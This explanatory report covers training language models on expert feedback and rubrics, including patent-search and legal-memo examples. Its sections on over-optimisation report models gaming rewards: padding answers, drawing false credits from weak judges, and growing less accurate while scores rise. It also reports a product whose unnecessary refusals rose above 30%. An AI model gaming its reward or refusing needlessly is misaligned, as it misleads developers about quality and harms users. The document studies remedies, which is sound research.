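
*Bureaucratic Backchannel* (Bateyko, Gosciak and colleagues, 2025) cites studies which found that patent grants also vary with examiners' available time, workplace and personal characteristics. Training on grants would pass some of that variation on to the model. For some requirements, there are also very few failures to learn from. Lee notes that nearly every application already satisfies the rule that an invention must be useful, so a reward model has almost no examples of useless inventions.

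Examiners' written reasons would be a much better source than their decisions alone because the reasons contain more information, just as Ames's critique contains more than Ames's preference for draft B. Lee wanted to use the reasons, but the public dataset of rejections lacked the patent text needed for training.

### Copying an expert's search

Training data can come from records of how experts worked, as well as records of what they decided. The Japan Patent Office publishes reports of searches for earlier inventions, many of which it commissions from registered search organisations. Each report lists the searcher's queries in order and the documents the searcher cited. In *Teaching Language Models to Narrow Boolean Patent Searches from Search Feedback*, Kawano, Marusaki and colleagues (2026) turned 38,397 of these reports into training data and tested models on 356 applications. A good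 search has to return the cited documents in a set small enough for someone to read.

| Search strategy | Cited documents found | Median size of the smallest set containing a found document |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 96.6% | 282 |
| Original model | 97.4% | 995 |
| Model trained to imitate experts | 79.8% | 768 |
| Same model after five rounds of credit for narrowing | 87.5% | 48.5 |
| Same model after five rounds of preference training | 99.2% | 129.5 |

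When trained only by imitation, the model missed a fifth of the documents. This was probably partly because it was copying reactions to information it didn't have. A searcher runs a query, sees how many documents it returns and reads some before writing the next query, but the model had to write its whole strategy before seeing any results.

Running the model's own queries and checking what they returned worked. In the narrowing method, a query gets credit if it keeps a cited document that an earlier query found, but in a smaller set. A set of h documents has the value 1 / (1 + (h/100)²). If the first query finds the only cited document among 1,000 others, the set's value is about 0.01. If the second query keeps that document in a set of 50, the value is 0.80, so the second query gets the difference, 0.79. Training then gives more weight to the queries that got credit. The other method scores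 each strategy as a whole and trains the model to prefer the better of two strategies.

Both methods still rely on experts, since the searchers decided which documents to cite. But the methods use the results of the experts' work and let the model find its own way to reach them. This seems to be the better way to use these records.

The model searched differently from the experts. Experts used patent classification codes in 38.5% of their queries, while the model trained on narrowing used them in 2.4%. Experts removed documents they had already seen in 65.4% of queries, compared with 4.4% for the model. Kawano and colleagues consider this a loss, because experts rely on these techniques to cover a field and to justify the scope of a search. The score also counts only the smallest set containing each document, so a model could score well with twenty nearly identical queries that leave a person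 with just as much to read.

### Examiners' corrections and complaints

*Artificial intelligence (AI) for patents* (Such, 2020), by an official at the US patent office, describes a plan to gather feedback from examiners through the office's normal processes and use it to improve a model that classifies applications by technology. By December 2020, a model was marking which classification symbols applied to an application's claims. *Patents artificial intelligence tools* (Such, 2021) reports that the model's results were close to those of a control group, 1.7% worse on one measure of agreement and 0.6% better on another. The office checked a sample of the model's work, and examiners could challenge classifications they thought were wrong.

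Patent examiners who challenge an application's classification symbols are experts who have to work with that application, but a challenge doesn't always mean that a symbol is wrong. The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) also used classification to decide who examined an application and how much time they got. An examiner might therefore challenge a symbol because it is wrong, because the application is unfamiliar, or because it needs more time than it was allotted. Only a written reason could distinguish these, and the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General found in *USPTO Needs to Improve Oversight and Implementation of Patent Classification* (2023) that examiners and reviewers often left inadequate comments. It also found repeated challenges to the same applications. The Office of Inspector General didn't accuse examiners of gaming the system, but its findings show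 that the records were inadequate to rule this out.

A missing challenge is also hard to interpret. Some examiners told the office that challenges took too much time, so they may have let errors pass. The two contractors who classify incoming applications had average error rates of 19% and 27% between March 2021 and December 2022, against a contractual limit of 10%. A model trained on every unchallenged classification symbol would learn some of those errors as correct answers.

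Examiners have also complained about the office's AI search tools. Bateyko and colleagues read 134 threads about AI on a Reddit forum for patent examiners, and found people who called the similarity search unreliable and said they rarely used it. IPWatchdog's *The USPTO's AI Agenda* (2026) quotes a reader who claims that examiners have repeatedly told managers the AI search is ineffective. This is weak evidence about the tools, because forum users may not be examiners, satisfied people have less reason to post, and the second claim is anonymous hearsay. IPWatchdog also reports that a pilot offering AI search results to applicants had drawn only 169 requests for 3,200 places by April 2026. That is also weak evidence, because the office charged a $450 fee until March and applicants aren't examiners.

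The complaints are more useful as a warning that the data may be biased. If the examiners who find a tool least helpful stop using it, their corrections are no longer recorded, and the remaining feedback comes from people the tool suits.

### When these labels are safe to use

Developers can use by-product labels if three conditions hold.

The model must be able to derive the correction from its input. Boyd's fix to the legal test in the driver memo meets this condition if the model had the current case law. A sentence about what the client said on the phone meets it only if the firm adds a note of the call to the input. This condition has the best evidence of the three, and software can check it fairly well.

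The correction must also reflect a shared standard. If Cole always replaces "however" with "but", a model trained on Cole's edits will learn to do that for everyone. Whether a standard is shared is much harder to check automatically. When the tagger that Jeong and colleagues used classified edits as global or personal, it agreed with nurse practitioners on only 13 of 25, and the nurses themselves were unanimous on just 16. Removing the edits it tagged as personal also made two of the three models improve less, so some of those edits were probably worth learning from. Asking two other lawyers whether they would have made the same change is slower but more reliable.

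Finally, the label must reflect the expert's judgement of the work rather than their workload or incentives. Lawyers have some reason to rewrite sound paragraphs when they bill by the hour, and to approve poor ones when they work for a fixed fee. Approvals need particular care because reviewers sometimes accept drafts too readily, as a later section describes.

The firm could test all three conditions at once on a random sample of 50 drafts. Lawyers who had no part in the original work would review the drafts, seeing only what the model saw, and the developers would compare the new corrections with the ones on file. At half an hour per draft and $300 an hour, the review would cost $7,500. If the two sets of corrections mostly matched, the firm could train on the rest of its files with some confidence.

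## Training past the point where the score tracks quality

Even if the firm solves all the earlier problems, and its labels are consistent and record what the lawyers think, training can still go wrong. It makes any behaviour that raises the proxy score more common, whether or not Ames would approve of it. Over-optimisation, which many papers call reward hacking, is training past the point where the proxy score and quality rise together.

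### Why label noise is a different problem

Mistakes in the labels are an obvious suspect, but on their own they cause a milder problem. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a judge model's score into three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise is random error in the labels, and collecting more labels averages it out. Bias favours the same kind of draft every time, as when a judge gives extra credit for length, so adding labels with the same bias only teaches that bias more reliably. Over-optimisation happens when training makes drafts fit the bias, for example by making them longer, instead of making them better.

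Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out what noise alone would do. If quality and noise are independent and both follow a bell curve, the share of a draft's score advantage that reflects real quality is:

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, the share is a half. On average, a memo that scores 2 points above the mean is then 1 point better than the mean, and one that scores 4 points above is 2 points better. Noise of this kind halves the benefit of training, but it can't explain why quality would fall while the score rises, because a higher score still means a better memo on average.

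Quality falls only if the reward model misjudges drafts unlike those the reviewers labelled. If the longer memo was nearly always the better one in the lawyers' comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is better. Training then produces memos longer than any the lawyers read, and their scores keep rising after the extra pages have stopped helping the client.

The two problems can overlap. A reward model fitted to a few hundred labels may learn a general rule from a mistaken label, and then score the same kind of draft too high every time.

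### Quality rises, peaks and falls

Gao and colleagues needed far more labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) in place of human labellers. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers and always chose the one it scored higher, so the labels contained no noise. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90% of these comparisons, then optimised a language model against the smaller models. As optimisation continued, the small model's score kept rising, but the large model's score, which the researchers treated as the true measure of quality, rose to a peak and then fell.

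The simplest kind of optimisation they tested is best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The true gain followed this formula:

gain = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the distance from the starting model, which developers penalise in reinforcement learning. α is the rate at which quality improves at first, and β reflects how misleading the reward model's scores become as d grows. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain is 0.8 at d = 1 and peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5. At d = 5 it returns to zero, so the chosen answers are no better than the model's average first attempt. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to results with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar curve, with the logarithm of d inside the brackets instead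 of d.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both made the fall less severe. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, though, the reward models did little better than chance. A firm that plans to collect 900 would be well below that number, although today's reward models start from much better language models and may need fewer. The penalty for straying from the reference model stopped the model earlier on the same curve but didn't raise the peak, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

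Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. They treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as true quality and trained much smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The largest gain in true quality grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were proportional to that quantity, going from 900 comparisons to 9,000 would increase it by only 16%. Their theory also implies that the distance a developer can safely allow grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

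Aouad and colleagues then added noise to the labels, so that 33.6% differed from the noiseless ones. The same relationship held, with a slightly looser fit. The researchers suspect that noise mainly increases the number of comparisons needed to see the pattern clearly. This is good evidence that noise and over-optimisation can be separate, serious problems for a developer, and that fixing one doesn't fix the other. But no people supplied labels in either study, so neither captures cases where reviewers prefer something that isn't good for them.

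### When the judge gives credit too easily

Rubric-based training can go wrong because the judge model misapplies the criteria or because the criteria are the wrong ones. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud and colleagues, describes an experiment designed to separate these two causes.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions or 19,806 scientific ones, each with its own machine-written rubric. The reward came from a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, in some runs and a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, in others. A panel of three even stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers against the same rubrics, but its marks weren't used in training. Any gap between the training judge's score and the panel's must therefore come from how the judges apply the criteria.

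The researchers measured this gap with an exploitation rate, which they calculated as follows:

1. Every 25 training steps, the model answers 300 test questions and the training judge marks every criterion.
2. The researchers pick out the new credits, meaning criteria that the training judge accepts now but rejected at the previous check.
3. The panel marks those criteria too.
4. The exploitation rate is the share of the new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject.

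If the new credits had a total weight of 30 and the panel unanimously rejected credits with a total weight of 12, the rate would be 40%. The measure is conservative because a credit counts as false only if every panel member rejects it.

| Training judge | Agreement with panel (medicine, science) | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9%, 75.8% | 39% rising to 65% | 63% rising to 75% |
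| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1%, 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run, about two thirds of what the weak judge newly credited was missing from the model's answers, according to the panel. For larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, this share also started near 39% and rose by about the same amount.

The rate could rise even if the model got no better at fooling the judge, because mistakes make up a larger share of new credits if real improvements run out. But the weak judge's score kept climbing after the panel's levelled off, so false credits were also accumulating.

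On an outside test of 1,000 HealthBench conversations, graded by a different model, the model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. That drop erased about a fifth of its gain (the paper's text reports 25%, but its own scores give 19%). The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316.

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 false credits by cause. In 36.0% of them, the criterion had several parts and the judge gave credit when the answer met only some, as if a memo earned full credit for stating the current legal test without applying it to the driver. In 34.6%, the judge credited a point that wasn't in the answer, often because a reader could infer it. In the other 29.4%, the judge matched too loosely, as if any discussion of employment status counted as naming the right test. The weak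 judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the share due to each cause was nearly the same. Splitting compound criteria into single points looks like an easy way to reduce the first kind of error.

The remaining 15 to 28% under the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, is harder to interpret because the panel may well be wrong when the two disagree. When the researchers compared all the judges with medical and scientific experts on a separate set of answers, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel members did. The weak judge matched them less well, so the contrast between the two kinds of run is more reliable.

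### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

A better judge doesn't help with faults the rubric doesn't cover. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the final medical model in the strong-judge run with those of the original, untrained model. Panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without them.

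The judges without rubrics also scored each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubrics are a plausible explanation. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content. Rubric writers can list what a good answer should contain fairly easily, but it is nearly impossible for them to list every way an answer could mislead. During training, the model's answers nearly tripled in length. They met more of the criteria for containing something (up from 27.6% to 42.5%) but slightly fewer of those for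 avoiding errors or unwanted content (down from 51.6% to 49.6%).

The longer answers contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to how many of the "contains something" criteria an answer met. The model may therefore have become less accurate mainly by saying more, which is still bad for a patient who acts on a false claim.

The 78.4% figure probably makes the trained model look worse than it is. The instructions for judging without a rubric told the judges to score a shorter, accurate answer above one that lists many items and gets several wrong. That is sensible for medicine, but it penalizes almost exactly the trained model's weakness. The comparison also involved no physicians. Still, all three judges agreed on the direction of the changes, and the fall in concision is too large for these limitations to explain.

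### How easy points outweigh a critical one

A rubric can also mislead even when it includes the most important criterion and the judge marks everything correctly. Suppose Ames writes one critical criterion for the driver memo, that the memo applies the current legal test, and gives it a weight of 5. Ames then adds five easy criteria, such as defining key terms and listing next steps, with a weight of 2 each, which brings the total weight to 15.

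A memo that applies the abandoned test but meets all five easy criteria scores 10/15, or 0.67. A memo that gets the law right but meets only two of the easy criteria scores 9/15, or 0.60, so training favours the memo that gets the law wrong.

Any weight above 6 for the critical criterion would reverse that result. But the effect of training also depends on how easily the model can earn each point. Suppose the model currently meets each of the five easy criteria half the time and the critical one, the legal test, 20% of the time. Learning to meet the easy ones every time would add 5 × 0.5 × 2/15, or 0.33, to its average reward. Doubling its success on the legal test, which is much harder, would add 0.2 × 5/15, or 0.07. Even if Ames doubled the critical weight to 10, the gains would be 0.25 and 0.10.

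*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes an experiment that detected this incentive before any training. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. The test takes few resources, and any developer with a rubric could run it.

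Then they trained Qwen3-4B on the ordinary weighted sum. Its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each case (coverage) rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria about making the right decision for the user (appropriateness) fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model produced more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the answer shouldn't bury the advice to seek care.

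The effect depends on the field. Appropriateness fell by about 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in general dialogue, but rose by 16 in writing. The researchers don't know why writing improved.

### Changing how the criteria add up

The most direct remedy is to stop easy points from making up for a critical failure. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task, and a group earns its weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its credit if the answer makes a serious error, such as delaying urgent care.

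In the driver example, Ames could group the legal test with two easy criteria that depend on it (weight 9) and put the other three in a second group (weight 6). The memo with the wrong law would then score 6/15, or 0.40. The memo with the right law would score 0.60 if the two easy criteria it met were the ones in the first group. Akyürek and colleagues' rule that an answer fails if it lacks a top-weighted item has a similar purpose.

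| Medical training of Qwen3-4B | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One group containing everything | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which is strong evidence that how criteria add up matters. Shorter answers and different weights made almost no difference. A penalty for moving away from the starting model helped only when it was so strong that the model stopped learning, much as Gao and colleagues had found.

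But even the best version stayed far below the untrained model. The researchers attribute the remaining loss to points that still add up across groups. The last row of the table fits poorly with that explanation, because a single group leaves nothing to add up, yet appropriateness was still only 36.9. A weak training signal may explain part of that low score, since most sets of answers to the same question received identical rewards. The rubrics also probably left out some of what the physicians cared about, as Mahmoud and colleagues argue.

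Training the same model to imitate the example answers that came with the rubrics raised appropriateness to 66.3 and improved the HealthBench score slightly more than grouped criteria did. Imitation also made the model worse in other areas, including a 5.7-point drop on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Still, a firm with a few hundred excellent memos should probably try training a model to imitate them before it builds an elaborate rubric.

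### Varying or repairing the rubric

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried a remedy that takes one line of code. At each training step, they removed a random 30 to 50% of a question's criteria from the reward and scored all the answers to that question on the rest. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a summary, then raises the reward only some of the time.

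When an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on medical rubrics without dropout, its score from a stronger judge on hard HealthBench questions peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge climbed to 72%. Dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1%. In science, the improvement was larger, from 50.4% to 57.4%. The biggest gain in medicine was 3 points, for a smaller model. Removing 60% of the medical criteria gave slightly worse results than removing none.

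These gains come from a slower decline rather than a higher peak. On the science test, the model without dropout peaked at 67.5% near step 200, ten points above the dropout model's average late in training. A developer who could have stopped training at that point would have had little need for dropout.

Random dropout is also as likely to remove a critical criterion as any other. If Ames's criterion on the legal test were dropped from half the updates, the memo with the wrong law would win each of those updates in which the remaining criteria scored the two memos differently. Yang, Guo and colleagues got better results by dropping similar criteria together, so that a near-duplicate couldn't keep rewarding the same trick. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers gave worse results than using no remedy. They suspect this concentrated the reward on the criteria the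 model was learning to exploit.

Developers can also look for gaps in a rubric before training starts. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which one model tries to write a bad answer that meets every criterion. For example, if a rubric on the capital of France checks only for "Paris", an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. If a second model confirms the fault, a third revises the rubric to catch it, and the cycle repeats for up to seven rounds.

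The repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, against 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. Models trained on them came first on 13 of 15 measures, though by less than two points each time. These results show that the rubrics improved, but they are only indirect evidence about over-optimisation, because Yang, Zhang and colleagues didn't track quality during training. The idea suits experts well. Ames could spend an hour trying to write the worst memo that would still get full marks, and would probably find gaps that a model would miss.

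A rubric could also change during training, but Shan and Shao warn that when a model and its criteria evolve together, the criteria may drift.

### Better judges and earlier stopping

Using a stronger judge is among the remedies with the clearest evidence. In the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, overall quality, as judged without a rubric, fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 with the weak judge and by 0.31 with the strong one. But a stronger judge is expensive to train with because it has to mark every answer. The one that Yang, Guo and colleagues used costs twenty times as much as their training judge, so they could afford it only for periodic checks.

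Periodic checks are enough for early stopping, which means keeping the version of the model from before quality began to fall. The training judge's score cannot show when to stop, because it was highest at or near the end of every run by Mahmoud and colleagues. They propose a signal that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developers compare how probable the model finds those answers with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In the runs with the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing in mid-training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

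This signal is easy to compute and worked in every run, but it measures how well the model follows the rubric, so it may miss whatever the rubric omits. The model trained with the strong judge kept improving by this measure until its run ended, yet judges without a rubric still preferred the original model.

Which measure a developer tracks matters more than exactly when training stops. In the study of grouped criteria, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 training steps under the ordinary weighted sum. A developer who tracked only coverage would have seen improvement and kept training.

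The firm therefore needs a check that uses neither the training judge nor the rubric. The lawyers' blind test on the 50 held-out questions is one, but it is too expensive to repeat throughout training. The firm could use a stronger judge model for frequent checks and save the lawyers for the versions it might release. It should also record the length of each memo. Length swayed the lawyers in *JudgmentBench*, so the firm's lawyers might also favor a model that has learned to pad its work.

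## Why each round needs judgements of the current model

The hypothetical firm plans to spread its 900 judgements over three rounds. The main reason not to collect them all at the start is distribution shift, a difference between the drafts that the lawyers labelled and the drafts that the model now produces. Otherwise, it would be simpler to collect all 900 on the first model's drafts and then train for as long as the blind tests improve. The cost would be the same, and nobody would have to wait for the lawyers between rounds.

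Suppose that in 60 of the first 100 pairs, exactly one draft applies the current legal test, and the lawyers always prefer that draft. A reward model that learns only to recognise the current test picks the right draft in those 60 pairs and guesses on the other 40, so it is right about 80% of the time. After training, the new model nearly always applies the current test. If only 4 of the next 100 pairs differ in this way, the same reward model is right about 52% of the time, barely better than chance. The lawyers now choose between drafts on other grounds, such as whether a memo covers an exception for part-time drivers, and the old labels contain little information about those. Training can also steer the model towards drafts that the reward model misjudges, as the previous section described.

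### The argument from imitation learning

Researchers studied a similar problem in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert's actions. Suppose a program learns to steer a car in a racing game from recordings of a skilled player. The player stays near the middle of the track, so the recordings contain almost no examples of steering back from the edge. If the program drifts to the edge, it has almost nothing to copy and will probably make more mistakes.

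Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, tested their method on a game like this. They started from an earlier result that a program that simply copies the expert, and errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, can make as many as T²ε mistakes over a task of T steps. With 100 steps and a 1% error rate, this gives 100² × 0.01 = 100 mistakes, so the program could get every step wrong.

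That is an upper limit. Mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length because a longer task has more steps where the first mistake can happen and more steps after it that can also go wrong. For example, suppose the program has a 1% chance of making its first mistake at each step and gets everything wrong afterwards. It then makes about 0.5 mistakes on average in a 10-step task and about 37 in a 100-step task, which is about 70 times as many mistakes in a task ten times as long.

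Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works as follows:

1. The expert does the task, and the program learns to copy the expert.
2. The program does the task, and the expert records the right action for each situation the program gets into.
3. The developers add these records to all the earlier ones, retrain the program on everything and return to step 2.
4. At the end, they keep whichever version does best in testing.

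With enough rounds, the limit on extra mistakes falls to roughly uTε, where T is the number of steps, ε is the error rate in the situations the program itself gets into, and u is the largest number of steps that one mistake can spoil if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If a mistake spoils only the step on which it happens, u is 1, and the limit for 100 steps at an error rate of 0.01 is 100 × 0.01 = 1 mistake. If the expert would need five steps to get back on course, u is about 5 and the limit is about 5 mistakes.

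This assumes that the expert can identify the right action in a situation they would never have got into, and can recover quickly. If the car has gone over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the limit is 100 again. It also assumes that the program can reach a 1% error rate in the messier situations its own mistakes create, which is harder than reaching it on the expert's recordings. The number of rounds the theory requires grows roughly with the length of the task, and the proof assumes that training has convenient mathematical properties, which it lacks for large neural networks.

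A language model faces a similar problem because it writes each piece of a memo based on what it has already written. If its second paragraph uses the abandoned legal test, the following paragraphs will tend to use it too. Memos that Ames wrote from scratch don't help much, because they never contain the mistake and so don't show how to recover from it. The closest equivalent of DAgger would be for Ames to write what should come next in the model's flawed draft.

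The firm's lawyers instead compare finished drafts. Reinforcement learning then trains the model on its own writing, so the model gets practice in the situations it creates, but the reward model has not been trained on the drafts this produces. The formula for the number of mistakes therefore doesn't apply to the firm's loop. The reasoning behind it still applies, because in both cases the expert's judgements need to cover the situations that training leads to.

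### Early evidence from language models

The first tests on language models are among the few that directly compared fresh and old labels, though they are now mainly of historical interest because the models were far weaker than today's.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 in two ways. In offline training, people labelled only the original model's outputs. In online training, they kept labelling the current model's outputs, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times.

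Fresh labels made no real difference to style. The models learned to continue a story cheerfully or with vivid description from 5,000 labels for each style. Raters preferred the online and offline models equally for cheerfulness, and preferred the online model 52–48 for description. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that style needs very little data because a language model can already tell cheerful text from gloomy text with few examples.

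Fresh labels seemed to matter for summaries. When both models were trained on 60,000 labels, raters preferred the online model on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit posts, but its table of results gives 64%.) However, in the same table, a model trained on 60,000 labels lost to one trained on 30,000 by 60% to 40% on the Reddit posts. The extra labels are unlikely to have done harm, so luck in a single training run can probably shift these results by a similar amount. The advantage of fresh labels is more believable because it appeared on both kinds of text, but the evidence is still weak.

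The online version also had a serious practical drawback. Labels went into training almost as soon as they arrived, so by the time anyone noticed a careless labeller, the reward model might already have learned from that person's work. The summaries ended up copying whole sentences from the source, and raters liked them better than summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters were mostly checking for copying because it is a quick way to confirm accuracy. Fresh labels don't help if reviewers are judging the wrong thing. The firm's plan follows the compromise the researchers recommended, collecting a batch of labels, checking it and training on it before collecting the next.

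Anthropic used this approach in 2022 with crowd workers. It trained the best model it could, collected comparisons of that model's answers, mixed them with the older comparisons and trained a new reward model and a new language model. In a controlled test, one model learned from about 44,000 comparisons of early models' answers. Another learned from the same number, split equally among early answers, answers that a reward model had selected as the best of several, and answers from models trained in later rounds. Crowd workers clearly preferred the second model. The number of labels can't explain this preference, but their variety may partly explain it, because the second set covered three kinds of answer instead of one.

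Anthropic also worried that its model's answers would become more alike over time, as they tend to in this kind of training. If the firm's model writes two nearly identical memos, the reward model learns very little from Ames's choice between them. As a partial solution, Anthropic collected answers from several versions of the model at once. Meta similarly had annotators compare answers from two variants of the model described in *Llama 2* (2023), and it also varied how much randomness went into the writing.

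Meta collected more than a million comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions by reinforcement learning and related methods. Its researchers warned that a reward model can quickly become less accurate if it isn't trained on the latest model's answers, so they gathered new comparisons before each new version. The third version, however, learned only from the best answers of the second, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. When the researchers brought back the best answers from all the earlier versions, the problem went away, although *Llama 2* gives no figures for this.

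### Reward models in a current product

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that companies rarely stop after one round of feedback training, and that they keep updating their comparisons, test questions and reward models. However, few companies publish results for each round.

Meta is an exception. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators compared the replies, rather than professionals in a particular field. Meta wanted people to use the characters more, so the results are evidence about how rounds work, but not about whether they improve professional writing.

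The researchers trained a new reward model after each batch of labels and tested it on every batch. The table shows how often each reward model picked the reply that annotators preferred in live chats. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Reward model trained on labels up to | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 60.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
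| October | 63.4% | 64.4% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| November | 64.5% | 62.4% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| December | 64.4% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

Each reward model did little better than guessing on batches collected after its training. Once the developers added a batch to the training labels, accuracy on that batch rose by 12 to 14 percentage points. The reward models also stayed accurate on older batches, which Nie and colleagues attribute to keeping the annotators' instructions consistent.

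This is evidence that old labels can be a poor guide to new replies, but changes in the chat model may not be the only reason. The September reward model did as badly on the October batch as on the December one, whereas we would expect a gradual decline in accuracy if changes in the chat model were the only cause. The batches may also have differed in other ways, such as which characters the annotators talked to. In either case, the remedy is to collect labels from the conditions in which the reward model will be used.

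Nie and colleagues also ran an experiment on real users. They trained two models from the same starting point, one on conversations with the latest version and the other on conversations with earlier versions. The first model scored 10.6% higher on how deeply users engaged and 1.6% higher on how regularly they engaged. These conversations include the model's own earlier replies, so the result fits the argument for DAgger quite well. However, both models learned from a reward model's scores, so the experiment tested the effect of fresh situations but not of fresh labels.

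Fresh labels in every round didn't stop one round from going too far. The reward model scored the twelfth version's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, which was unusually high, but only 43.7% of the time on conversations from internal testing. When Meta released this version, depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. The developers now aim for a win rate of about 60% per round and treat anything above 65% as a warning. That threshold rests mainly on one failure, so other developers shouldn't copy it. Still, taking a smaller step and then collecting new labels seems sensible.

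The later versions recovered, which gives some support to the idea that each round corrects faults the last one left. The twelfth version had also started to overuse emojis, which the developers reduced by changing the annotators' instructions and the training data. But rounds also introduced faults. Unnecessary refusals in internal tests rose above 30% in the fifth and sixth versions before settling at around 20%. The developers could correct these faults because they were measuring them. If no lawyer notices a fault in a legal memo and no test measures it, the fault could persist through any number of rounds.

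### Why unlimited old labels may not be enough

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even an unlimited number of labels on the first model's drafts may not lead to the best model.

The problem arises when a reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly. Suppose the lawyers like three-page memos best, but the reward model is so simple that it can learn only "longer is better" or "shorter is better". The first model's memos are nearly all one or two pages long, so the reward model learns that longer is better. Even if a few run to five pages, they are too rare to change which rule fits best, and another million labels on memos like these would only confirm it. Once training with this rule has led the model to write five-page memos, "shorter is better" would be more accurate.

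If the reward model could represent the lawyers' real preference, which peaks at three pages, unlimited labels would in principle be enough. Real reward models are much more flexible than the one in this example, but lawyers' real preferences are also much more complicated than preferring three pages.

Ackermann and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no new labels. They retrain the reward model on the old comparisons but give more weight to pairs that the current model would be likely to write:

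weight = (P_now(A) / P_old(A)) × (P_now(B) / P_old(B))

P_now and P_old are the probabilities of a draft under the current model and the original model. If the current model is 20 times as likely to write draft A and 5 times as likely to write draft B, the pair gets a weight of 20 × 5 = 100. In the example above, the few comparisons of five-page memos would count for much more, and the reward model could learn the right rule for the drafts it now has to score.

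In tests on summarising Reddit posts, a larger reward model replaced the human labellers. A model with 1 billion parameters beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time with ordinary training and 73.6% of the time with two rounds of reweighting.

The reweighting may not account for most of the improvement. Extreme weights make training unstable, so the researchers raised each weight to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of 100 into about 1.005. They also penalised the model for moving away from its latest version instead of from the original. In a separate set of single runs, the model won 59.6% of the time with ordinary training, 67.5% with the new penalty alone, and 71.7% with the full method. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came with the new penalty.

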